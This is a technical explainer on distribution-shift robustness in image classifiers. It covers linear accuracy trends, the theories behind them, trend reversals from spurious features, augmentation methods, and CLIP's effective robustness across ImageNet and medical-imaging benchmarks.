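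Some of the shuffling is noise. Barlow Twins drops from fourth place to seventh on ImageNet-V2, but only 0.2 points separate those places, a gap too small for a test of 10,000 pictures to resolve. On ImageNet-A, no model is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the standard test, so they all fall on the flat side of the knee, where scores are tiny. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy across all twelve methods is about 0.77. This is higher than the Pearson correlation, partly because OBoW's unusual 3.3% pulls the straight-line fit away from the other methods.

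Neither explanation accounts for the results on renditions and sketches. MoCo has slightly lower standard accuracy than DINO but beats it by 5.5 points on 30,000 renditions and by 6.9 points on about 51,000 sketches, far more than chance would produce.

Model size may matter in a similar way. Miller and colleagues found that size only moves a model along the line, but *CNS-Bench* (2025), which varies the strength of each image shift continuously, found a small additional effect. Standard and shifted accuracy were again correlated, yet within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, larger models withstood the shifts better than their standard accuracy alone would explain, with a partial correlation of about 0.36 in absolute value.

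## Why the trend appears and where it fails

Classical theory about distribution shift does not predict a line. Work on *domain adaptation*, which means training a model on one distribution in order to use it on another, usually offers a guarantee of the form

$$\left|\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\right|\le d(D,D'),$$

where $D$ is the training distribution, $D'$ is the shifted one and $d$ is a distance between them. A common choice for $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

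On a plot of shifted against standard accuracy, this bound allows models to lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal. Some models' accuracy dropped by about 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, so $d$ must be at least 0.14 there. A model with 76% standard accuracy could then score anything from 62% to 90% on the shifted test set, and many weaker models could outscore it. In practice, almost every model falls within two points of the trend line. As Miller and colleagues point out, the bound makes shifted accuracy predictable only when it nearly equals standard accuracy, but on real test sets shifted accuracy is often both predictable and much lower. Something about the shifts or the models must therefore keep models out of most of the band.

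### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, with a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The two classes form round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same variance in every direction:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

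The shift changes the centres and the spread of the clouds to

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma.$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 brings the classes closer together, and a $\gamma$ above 1 makes the data noisier. $\Delta$ is a random unit vector, and $\beta$ sets how far the centres move along it.

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. For an example of class $+1$, this quantity follows a normal curve with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, and the answer is right when it comes out positive. Class $-1$ is the mirror image, so

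$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right).$$

Putting the shifted centre and spread into the same formula and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)\big)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)\big)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line on probit axes with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term is the classifier's own deviation from that line, and it depends on the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and the cosine of the angle is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

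$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)\big)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues simulated this with $d=100{,}000$, $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma\approx0.032$. For a classifier with 90% standard accuracy, the line predicts 81.5% accuracy after the shift, and the random term typically changes this by about 1.3 points. At 95% standard accuracy, the prediction is 87.5%. The 5-point increase in standard accuracy raises predicted shifted accuracy by 6 points, even though the probit slope is only 0.7. A slope above 1 in plain percentages, like those Recht and colleagues found, therefore does not necessarily mean a slope above 1 on probit axes. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the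 theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The trend depends on the assumption that $\Delta$ is independent of $\theta$. Any classifier trained only on samples from $D$ satisfies this assumption, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data, because those samples contain no information about the direction of the shift. In this model, ordinary design choices can therefore only move a classifier along the line. Extra training data can break the independence in the classifier's favour if they carry information about $\Delta$.

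An adversary who knows the classifier can point $\Delta$ directly against its weights. The cosine is then $-1$ instead of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so high dimension no longer offers any protection. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues aimed the shift at a single classifier and gave $\Delta$ a length of 0.03. With the parameters above, that lowers the accuracy of a classifier with 90% standard accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%. This shift is 3% as long as the random one but does more than nine times the usual damage, which is why robustness to gradient-based attacks does not follow the trend.

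The theorem assumes that the data form round Gaussian clouds, which photographs do not. Its line also always passes through 50% on both axes, while the lines fitted to real data need an offset as well as a slope. The theorem is best read as proof that a tight line below the diagonal can arise without any special property of neural networks.

### Models that succeed on the same pictures

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, make no assumption about the shape of the data and start instead from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same pictures right. For any two models, they define the *dominance probability* as the share of pictures that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, it would be 14%. Among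 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs, which means that the more accurate model mostly gets right the pictures that the weaker one does, plus some others.

Suppose three models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each solves everything that the weaker ones solve. The pictures then fall into layers: all three models solve the first 60%, the better two solve the next 10%, and only the best solves the 10% after that. On a new test set the layers may have different sizes, but the three models stay on a line as long as the second and third layers grow or shrink at about the same rate. The argument therefore needs a second condition, which limits how much the frequency of such groups of pictures can change. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%, with a margin of error below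 one percentage point.

Neither condition is enough alone, as two of Mania and Sra's constructed examples show.

| Accuracy (%) | Model A | Model B | Model C | B's distance from the line through A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 60 | 70 | 80 | |
| Layered models, large shift | 50 | 90 | 90 | 20 points above |
| Independent mistakes, shift the size of ImageNet-V2's | 64.6 | 57.3 | 82.6 | 16.3 points below |

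With perfectly layered models and a shift the size of ImageNet-V2's, model B could be up to 5.5 points off the line. With a more realistic dominance probability of 5%, the limit is 8.4 points. These are worst cases, and none of the 66 real models is more than about one point from the probit trend line. Mania and Sra therefore explain why there is a rough line better than why the models follow it so closely. They also found that two straight line segments fit the ImageNet-V2 scores almost as well as the probit curve, so the success of the probit scale may be partly luck.

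They do not explain why the models are so alike, which could be because of shared training data or shared design. But on their account, a model can leave the trend line only if it succeeds on different pictures from its predecessors, or on kinds of picture that are much more common in the new test set.

### Noise that hurts some models more than others

The Gaussian model also predicts when the linear trend should fail. If the training data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all directions, classifiers that rely on low-variance directions lose the most accuracy. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and another 0.01, and two classifiers each reach 90% accuracy by using only one of them. Noise of variance 0.1 raises the variance in the first direction by a tenth and in the second to 11 times its original value. The first classifier's accuracy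 drops to 89% and the second's to 65%. Their standard accuracy was equal, so it could not have predicted this difference. If the noise variance were proportional to the data variance in each direction, both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy and the trend would hold.

Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise gives one of the worst fits of any corruption. With the usual *isotropic* noise, which is equally strong in every direction, R-squared was 0.44. When they replaced it with noise of similar strength that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R-squared for the same models rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the covariance mismatch causes much of the scatter for this corruption. It doesn't show which shifts will fit the trend well in general, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain why fog, with an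 R-squared of 0.99, fits better than noise.

Miller and colleagues report straighter trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. In the body of their paper they say this holds for every corruption, but in the appendix they say only that it holds for many. They do not explain the difference, so an R-squared from one benchmark is a poor guide to the other, even for a corruption with the same name.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

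Camelyon17 is closer to a real safety problem than any of the noise experiments. Models must decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. They train on about 302,000 patches from three hospitals, and the shifted test set has about 85,000 patches from a fourth, where staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. R-squared was 0.40. A hospital that chose among these models by standard accuracy could end up with one that did no better than chance on its own slides.

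Random variation between training runs does not explain the spread, since averaging each model over ten runs left R-squared at 0.39. Fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet gave an even weaker fit, with an R-squared of 0.05. Randomly varying the colours of the training patches, to imitate differences in staining, raised accuracy at the new hospital and increased R-squared to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. However, all the models trained this way had high standard accuracy, so it is unknown whether the fit would be as tight for weaker models.

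Part of the scatter may come from the test set. Its 85,000 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the set provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests. To test the effect of such repetition, Miller and colleagues built artificial test sets from altered copies of CIFAR-10 images, varying the number of originals. The fit improved as that number grew from a few to hundreds, with R-squared rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit far less.

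A flawed standard test set can also weaken the trend. An early version of the iWildCam benchmark, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, put frames from the same burst into both the training set and the standard test set. Standard accuracy therefore partly measured memorization of nearly identical frames, and it correlated much more weakly with accuracy on new cameras than it did after the benchmark's makers separated the sets by date.

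### When better standard accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

The trend can break down into scatter, or it can reverse. A reversal is worse, because choosing the model with the best standard accuracy then means choosing one with poor shifted accuracy. The suspected cause is usually a *spurious feature*, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. If cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the shifted test photographs, a classifier that relies on the grass gains standard accuracy but loses shifted accuracy.

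Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained only the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised standard accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The range of standard accuracy was narrow, so the team also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to use different features. These layers covered a much wider range, across which accuracy at the new hospital first rose with standard accuracy, then peaked and fell.

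Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of how they selected models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points spread vertically and the downward slopes were no longer visible. Researchers who discard every model with less than the best standard accuracy also miss trade-offs, because they remove the models that would reveal them. Using standard methods without a diversity penalty, Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

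Their evidence shows that reversals happen in real data but, as they acknowledge, not how often. On Camelyon17, the clearest reversals come from an unusual training method applied only to the final layers. The best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat all of these models on both tests, so the trade-off is not inevitable on this dataset.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify more specific conditions under which the trend can reverse, namely wrong labels in the training data combined with features that are irrelevant to the task. One experiment used satellite pictures in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label. They gave the training pictures wrong labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks in different ways. Among networks that had memorised the whole training set,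 including the wrong labels, higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Without wrong labels, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fully memorised the noisy set, for instance because training stopped early. In a version of MNIST, the classic set of handwritten digits, with colour as the misleading clue, the correlation was likewise positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high ones.

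To memorise a wrong label, a network needs some way to tell that one example from its neighbours, and irrelevant "nuisance" features provide it. Each adds only a little weight, which does little harm on ordinary data. A shift that moves many of these features at once can add up to a large error. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier uses $n$ nuisance features with weights between $a$ and $b$ in size, that the shift pushes against those weights by at least $g$ on average, with random spread $s$, and that no example lies further than $m$ on the correct side of the boundary. If $m$ is smaller than $nag$, the shift makes the classifier misjudge an example it had right with probability at least

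$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{n\,(ag-m/n)^2}{2s^2b^2}.$$

With $a=b=s=1$, $g=0.2$ and $m=10$, the guaranteed error rate is 39% for 100 nuisance features and 99.8% for 400. More training data can therefore increase the error, because at a constant rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more of them, and memorising them spreads weight over more nuisance features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, standard accuracy rose with the size of the training set while shifted accuracy fell.

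This theorem and that of Miller and colleagues reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the direction of the shift. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the direction is random, so the shift's effects across a classifier's weights nearly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues assume that the shift works against the weights on average, and argue that exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Which assumption is more accurate will vary from shift to shift. The satellite experiment uses an extreme rate of wrong labels, so it demonstrates a mechanism more than it represents a typical dataset.

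### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts at all

If spurious features can reverse the trend, its persistence on so many benchmarks needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that networks rarely depend on such features to a harmful degree. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, favour another, that most of the benchmarks don't test whether models depend on these features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this dependence, and show that the positive trend disappears when those conditions hold. They also audited leading datasets and found that most still show the trend. By their argument, these datasets are probably the wrong tests for this kind of robustness.

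Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* explains the paper with an example of cows and grass, which shows how a benchmark can miss the problem. Suppose the background correctly indicates the animal in 95% of training photographs. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95%, and one that uses only the animal's shape scores 90%. If the background is correct in 92% of the shifted photographs, the background classifier still scores higher, 92% to 90%, as standard accuracy predicts. The order reverses only when the background is correct less than 90% of the time. A shift can therefore weaken a spurious feature considerably and still leave the models that depend on it with higher scores.

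A benchmark that fails this test may still be good for another purpose. Fog and blur in ImageNet-C leave the cow on its grass, so a good score is evidence of how well the network handles fog and blur, but not that it has learned what a cow looks like. ImageNet-A comes closer to a test for shortcuts, since misleading surroundings cause many of the errors networks make on it. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that naturally change the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

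An average can also hide subsets of examples where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a positive trend over a whole test set can come from pooling very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for a subset on which the trend breaks down. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the search used thousands of trained models to pick out examples that the models with the best standard accuracy got wrong, excluding those that are simply hard to classify. A search through enough examples would find such a subset by chance, so the result depends on the subsets having something in common. The researchers report that the subsets do have something in common and that they exist across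 widely used benchmarks.

### Rankings that change with severity

Averages over levels of severity raise the same problem. *CNS-Bench* uses an image generator to create 14 gradual shifts, including heavy snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style. It tests more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives the accuracy of five of them, in percent, averaged over all the shifts. ViT is an early vision transformer, DeiT3 is a similar network with a newer training recipe, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and VMamba is a state-space model, a newer type of network.

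| Model | No shift | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 84 | 79 |
| VMamba-B | 91 | 91 | 85 | 80 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 88 | 80 | 73 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 86 | 77 | 69 |

The order barely changes in these averages. ConvNeXt loses its small lead at the highest strength, and the two weakest models keep their places. For individual shifts, *CNS-Bench* ranked architectures by how much accuracy they lost. That ranking stayed the same at every strength of cartoon style but changed for painting style, where ViT lost less than the others at low strength and more at high strength. The ranking also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. Rankings by accuracy loss can change even when rankings by accuracy do not, so these results are more relevant to relative mCE than to mCE.

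How models fail as a shift grows also depends on the type of shift. Errors accumulate gradually with snow, but with cartoon style many appear at once around strength 1.5, perhaps because the networks start to classify images as "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes. For someone deciding when a camera system should stop relying on its own predictions, the strength at which it fails may be more useful than its average score.

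### What gives a shifted test set information of its own

A test set can cause a large drop in accuracy without measuring anything new. If a shift lowers every model's accuracy in proportion, the new scores provide the same information as standard accuracy. They add information when the shift changes how useful some feature is *and* the models being compared rely on that feature to different degrees. If all the models rely equally on grass to recognize cows, even a well-designed test with cows on sand will lower every score without separating the models.

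Scatter around the trend line is not informative by itself. On Camelyon17, some of it may reflect peculiarities of the ten test slides. Dividing the test set into independent parts, by slide or by hospital, shows whether the same models lie above the line in each part. If they do, the scatter reflects a consistent difference between models with equal standard accuracy.

On CIFAR-10-C, a model's score under fog adds almost no information beyond its standard accuracy, though its score under Gaussian noise may add more. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C weights every corruption equally, even if some don't help distinguish models with similar standard accuracy.

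## What lifts a model above the trend: training methods and training data

If robustness is distinct from standard accuracy, some change to a model should raise its shifted accuracy by more than its standard accuracy predicts. The amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds the trend line is its effective robustness. Researchers have looked for effective robustness in models trained with new methods on the usual photographs, and in models trained on larger or more varied collections of photographs.

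### Training on distorted pictures

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet-C's own distortions, such as fog and noise, tend to learn only those distortions. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a wide variety of mild distortions, built from simple operations such as rotating or shifting the picture. It leaves out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C's distortions, including changes to brightness and contrast.

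For each picture $x$, AugMix builds three chains of one to three random operations. It averages the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, then blends the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x),$$

where $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blending keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations might not. AugMix makes two such versions of each picture and adds a penalty when the network treats them differently from the original. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities that the network gives to the original and the two versions, and $M$ is their average, the penalty is proportional to

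$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone lowered a network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and the complete method lowered it to 11.2%.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The first four rows come from *AugMix*. The last two are among the lowest scores collected in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023). PRIME chooses image transformations that are as varied as possible, and RoHL smooths the output of the network's first layer, which makes the network less sensitive to fine-grained noise.

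| Training | Error on clean pictures (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Restyled pictures added | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and restyled pictures | 25.2 | 64.9 |
| PRIME | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| RoHL | 22.7 | 47.9 |

Higher accuracy on clean pictures explains little of these drops in mCE. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 8 points while clean error fell by 6.3. At that rate, AugMix's 1.5-point gain on clean pictures accounts for only about 2 of the 12 points it takes off mCE. Training on restyled pictures lowers mCE even though it makes the network less accurate on clean ones. Small differences between papers deserve little weight, however, because the ordinary ResNet-50 in this table has the same clean error as the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested but an mCE 4 points higher.

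AugMix also improves calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four networks. Better corruption scores do not always come with better calibration. Wang and colleagues found that many modern networks make far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but have less reliable confidence.

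*Adversarial training* uses gradient-based attacks as the distortion. At each step, the training program searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the network's loss $L$, then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training uses pictures altered to raise the network's error, with the change to each pixel limited to $\varepsilon$, typically a few brightness levels out of 255. Searching for these alterations makes training roughly ten times slower. In the *AugMix* experiments, adversarial training lowered average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 27.2% but raised error on clean pictures from 5.4% to 17.3%. The gap between clean and corrupted error shrank from 23.6 points to 9.9, mostly because the networks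 got worse on clean pictures.

### From damaged pictures to natural shifts

A training method that helps with artificial fog is more valuable if it also helps with natural changes in images. Taori and colleagues compared each non-standard model's effective robustness on corrupted images with its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The Pearson correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to gradient-based attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions produced no substantial effective robustness on the new test sets.

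Adversarial training helped with one natural shift. Two video test sets score a model on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, and the differences between these frames resemble the small changes in an attack. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But for ResNet-50s, relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training still gave higher accuracy on the worst frames.

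Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion. They assembled ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and introduced a new augmentation, DeepAugment. It passes each training picture through a network built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly disrupting the network's weights and internal signals, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with far more varied distortions than a rotation produces. They report that DeepAugment beats other augmentations on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The error rates on ImageNet-R were as follows.

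| Model | Error on ordinary pictures of the 200 classes (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pretrained on about ten times more data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 6.8 | 58.7 |

AugMix alone does about as well as using a bigger network, on both kinds of picture, so its result is weak evidence of a separate kind of robustness. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is much stronger evidence, because it cuts the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on ordinary pictures stays almost the same. Taori and colleagues later measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for this combination on ImageNet-R.

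The disagreement is largely about which natural shift to test. These augmentations add strange textures. Paintings and embroideries also have strange textures, which make them hard for a network that relies on texture. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 have the same textures as the originals, so reducing a network's dependence on texture helps little there. Hendrycks and colleagues found similar limits with shop fronts from Google Street View. Networks trained on North American shops made about twice as many errors on French ones, and no augmentation helped much. But augmentation did help on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, even though the blur was real. Robustness to damaged pictures therefore transfers to some natural shifts, mainly those that alter textures and fine detail.

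### Larger and more varied training sets

Taori and colleagues found that only training on more data helped with several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for a network trained with JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million pictures. A ResNet-101 also trained on JFT scored −0.23. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so sampling error alone is nearly a point either way. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained on extra data reached 29.1 points.

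CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, produced a clearer gain on ImageNet-V2. It learns to match pictures with their captions and can classify without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called *zero-shot* classification. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a volcano" for every class, and CLIP picks the phrase that best matches the picture. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP loses about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. CLIP's lead was far larger on ImageNet-A, at more than 60 points in tests by Taesiri and colleagues.

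CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate them. They first tested whether captions matter. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained a CLIP-style model on these captions and another model on the usual labels for the same images. Both fell near the same trend line on most shifts. Starting the caption model from OpenAI's trained language component raised its accuracy but added no effective robustness.

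They also ran the reverse test, keeping the varied pictures and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, using first the pictures alone and then labels that a program assigned by searching the captions for class names. The program found labels for only 11% of the pictures. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP trained on the same pictures with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

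Other explanations for CLIP's robustness did no better. Changing the wording of the phrases sometimes raised effective robustness, but only as much as replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses would. Models that other researchers trained on ImageNet alone with CLIP's type of objective gained little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already shown that adding more pictures from the *same* source does not change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

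Their experiments support this well for models of modest accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments covered only that range, and calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. The experiments also explain little about ImageNet-A, where CLIP's advantage is so large, because the caption-trained models scored at most 3% there, too low to reveal a difference in robustness.

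### Fine-tuning removes the surplus

Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they take one trained on a large dataset and continue training it on data for a specific task. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after each pass through the data. In networks trained on JFT and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then fell. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained on ImageNet from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

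Shifted accuracy kept rising during fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned network is the better choice for pictures like those in ImageNet-V2. Its effective robustness still fell to zero, because shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the trend line predicts from the gain in standard accuracy. In other settings, fine-tuning does damage. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) took models trained on varied scans and fine-tuned them on one new dataset at a time. Each improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others.

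According to Mania and Sra's explanation of the trend, a model can leave the line only by succeeding on different pictures from ordinary models. The models at their peak fit this explanation. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, but the best of the effectively robust JFT networks got 10% of these right, and CLIP got about 8%. The JFT network's 237 successes were spread over 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues could find no pattern in them. After full fine-tuning, the network's successes and failures again resembled those of ordinary models.

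Preserving what a network learned earlier does not preserve its effective robustness. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet after it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10 was no higher. Retraining only the final layer doesn't help either. CLIP with a new final layer for ImageNet had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning and found that retraining only the final layer gave the lowest robustness to new kinds of picture, 61% against 73% for retraining the whole network.

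### Which test counts as standard?

Measuring effective robustness requires a standard test that matches the training data. ImageNet's test set matches for a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so for CLIP that test is itself a shifted one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. Each group looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's data. The YFCC models mostly had the higher trend line when ImageNet was the standard test, and the ImageNet models mostly had it when held-out YFCC pictures were.

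Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard accuracies at once, one for each training set. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on held-out pictures from the other collection, the prediction is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

A plane replaces the trend line and is fitted to models trained on either collection or on mixtures of the two. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under the shift minus $\beta(x,y)$, the accuracy the plane predicts.

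Suppose that $w_x=0.5$, $w_y=0.6$ and $b=-0.5$. An ImageNet-trained model and a web-trained model both score 60% on ImageNet, but on pictures from the web they score 22% and 65% respectively. The plane predicts accuracies of about 26% and 52% on the shifted test. If the models score exactly that, the web-trained model appears to have 26 points of effective robustness when ImageNet is the only standard test, but none when the web pictures count as a second standard test.

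Shi and colleagues fitted such planes to just over 100 models for each of two comparisons, ImageNet with YFCC and ImageNet with 15 million captioned web pictures from LAION. Average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 2.59 to 0.77 percentage points for YFCC models and from 5.96 to zero for LAION models. The next table uses their published averages to show how far these models stood above the ImageNet-trained ones, in percentage points of effective robustness.

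| Shifted test | YFCC, one standard test | YFCC, two | LAION, one standard test | LAION, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.2 | 0.8 | 16.3 | −0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

A second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so it's better to check the plane's predictions on other models. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, which weren't used for fitting, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. ImageNet-R was an exception, with 7.5 of their original 39.8 points of effective robustness remaining. Another exception was WiSE-FT, a method that averages a CLIP model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Starting from LAION-trained models, it kept 4.7 points on average, with 10.2 on sketches but under 1 on ImageNet-V2.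 Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because it's unclear what the training distribution of an averaged network is.

They also left out ImageNet-A because its trend bends. CLIP's very high score there has therefore not been through this test.

### Are the shifted pictures still unfamiliar?

The plane shows that CLIP's shifted accuracy is about what one would expect from a model that does well on both ImageNet and web pictures. It does not show why doing well on web pictures helps with sketches. The web contains many sketches, so they are not a new kind of picture for a model trained on them.

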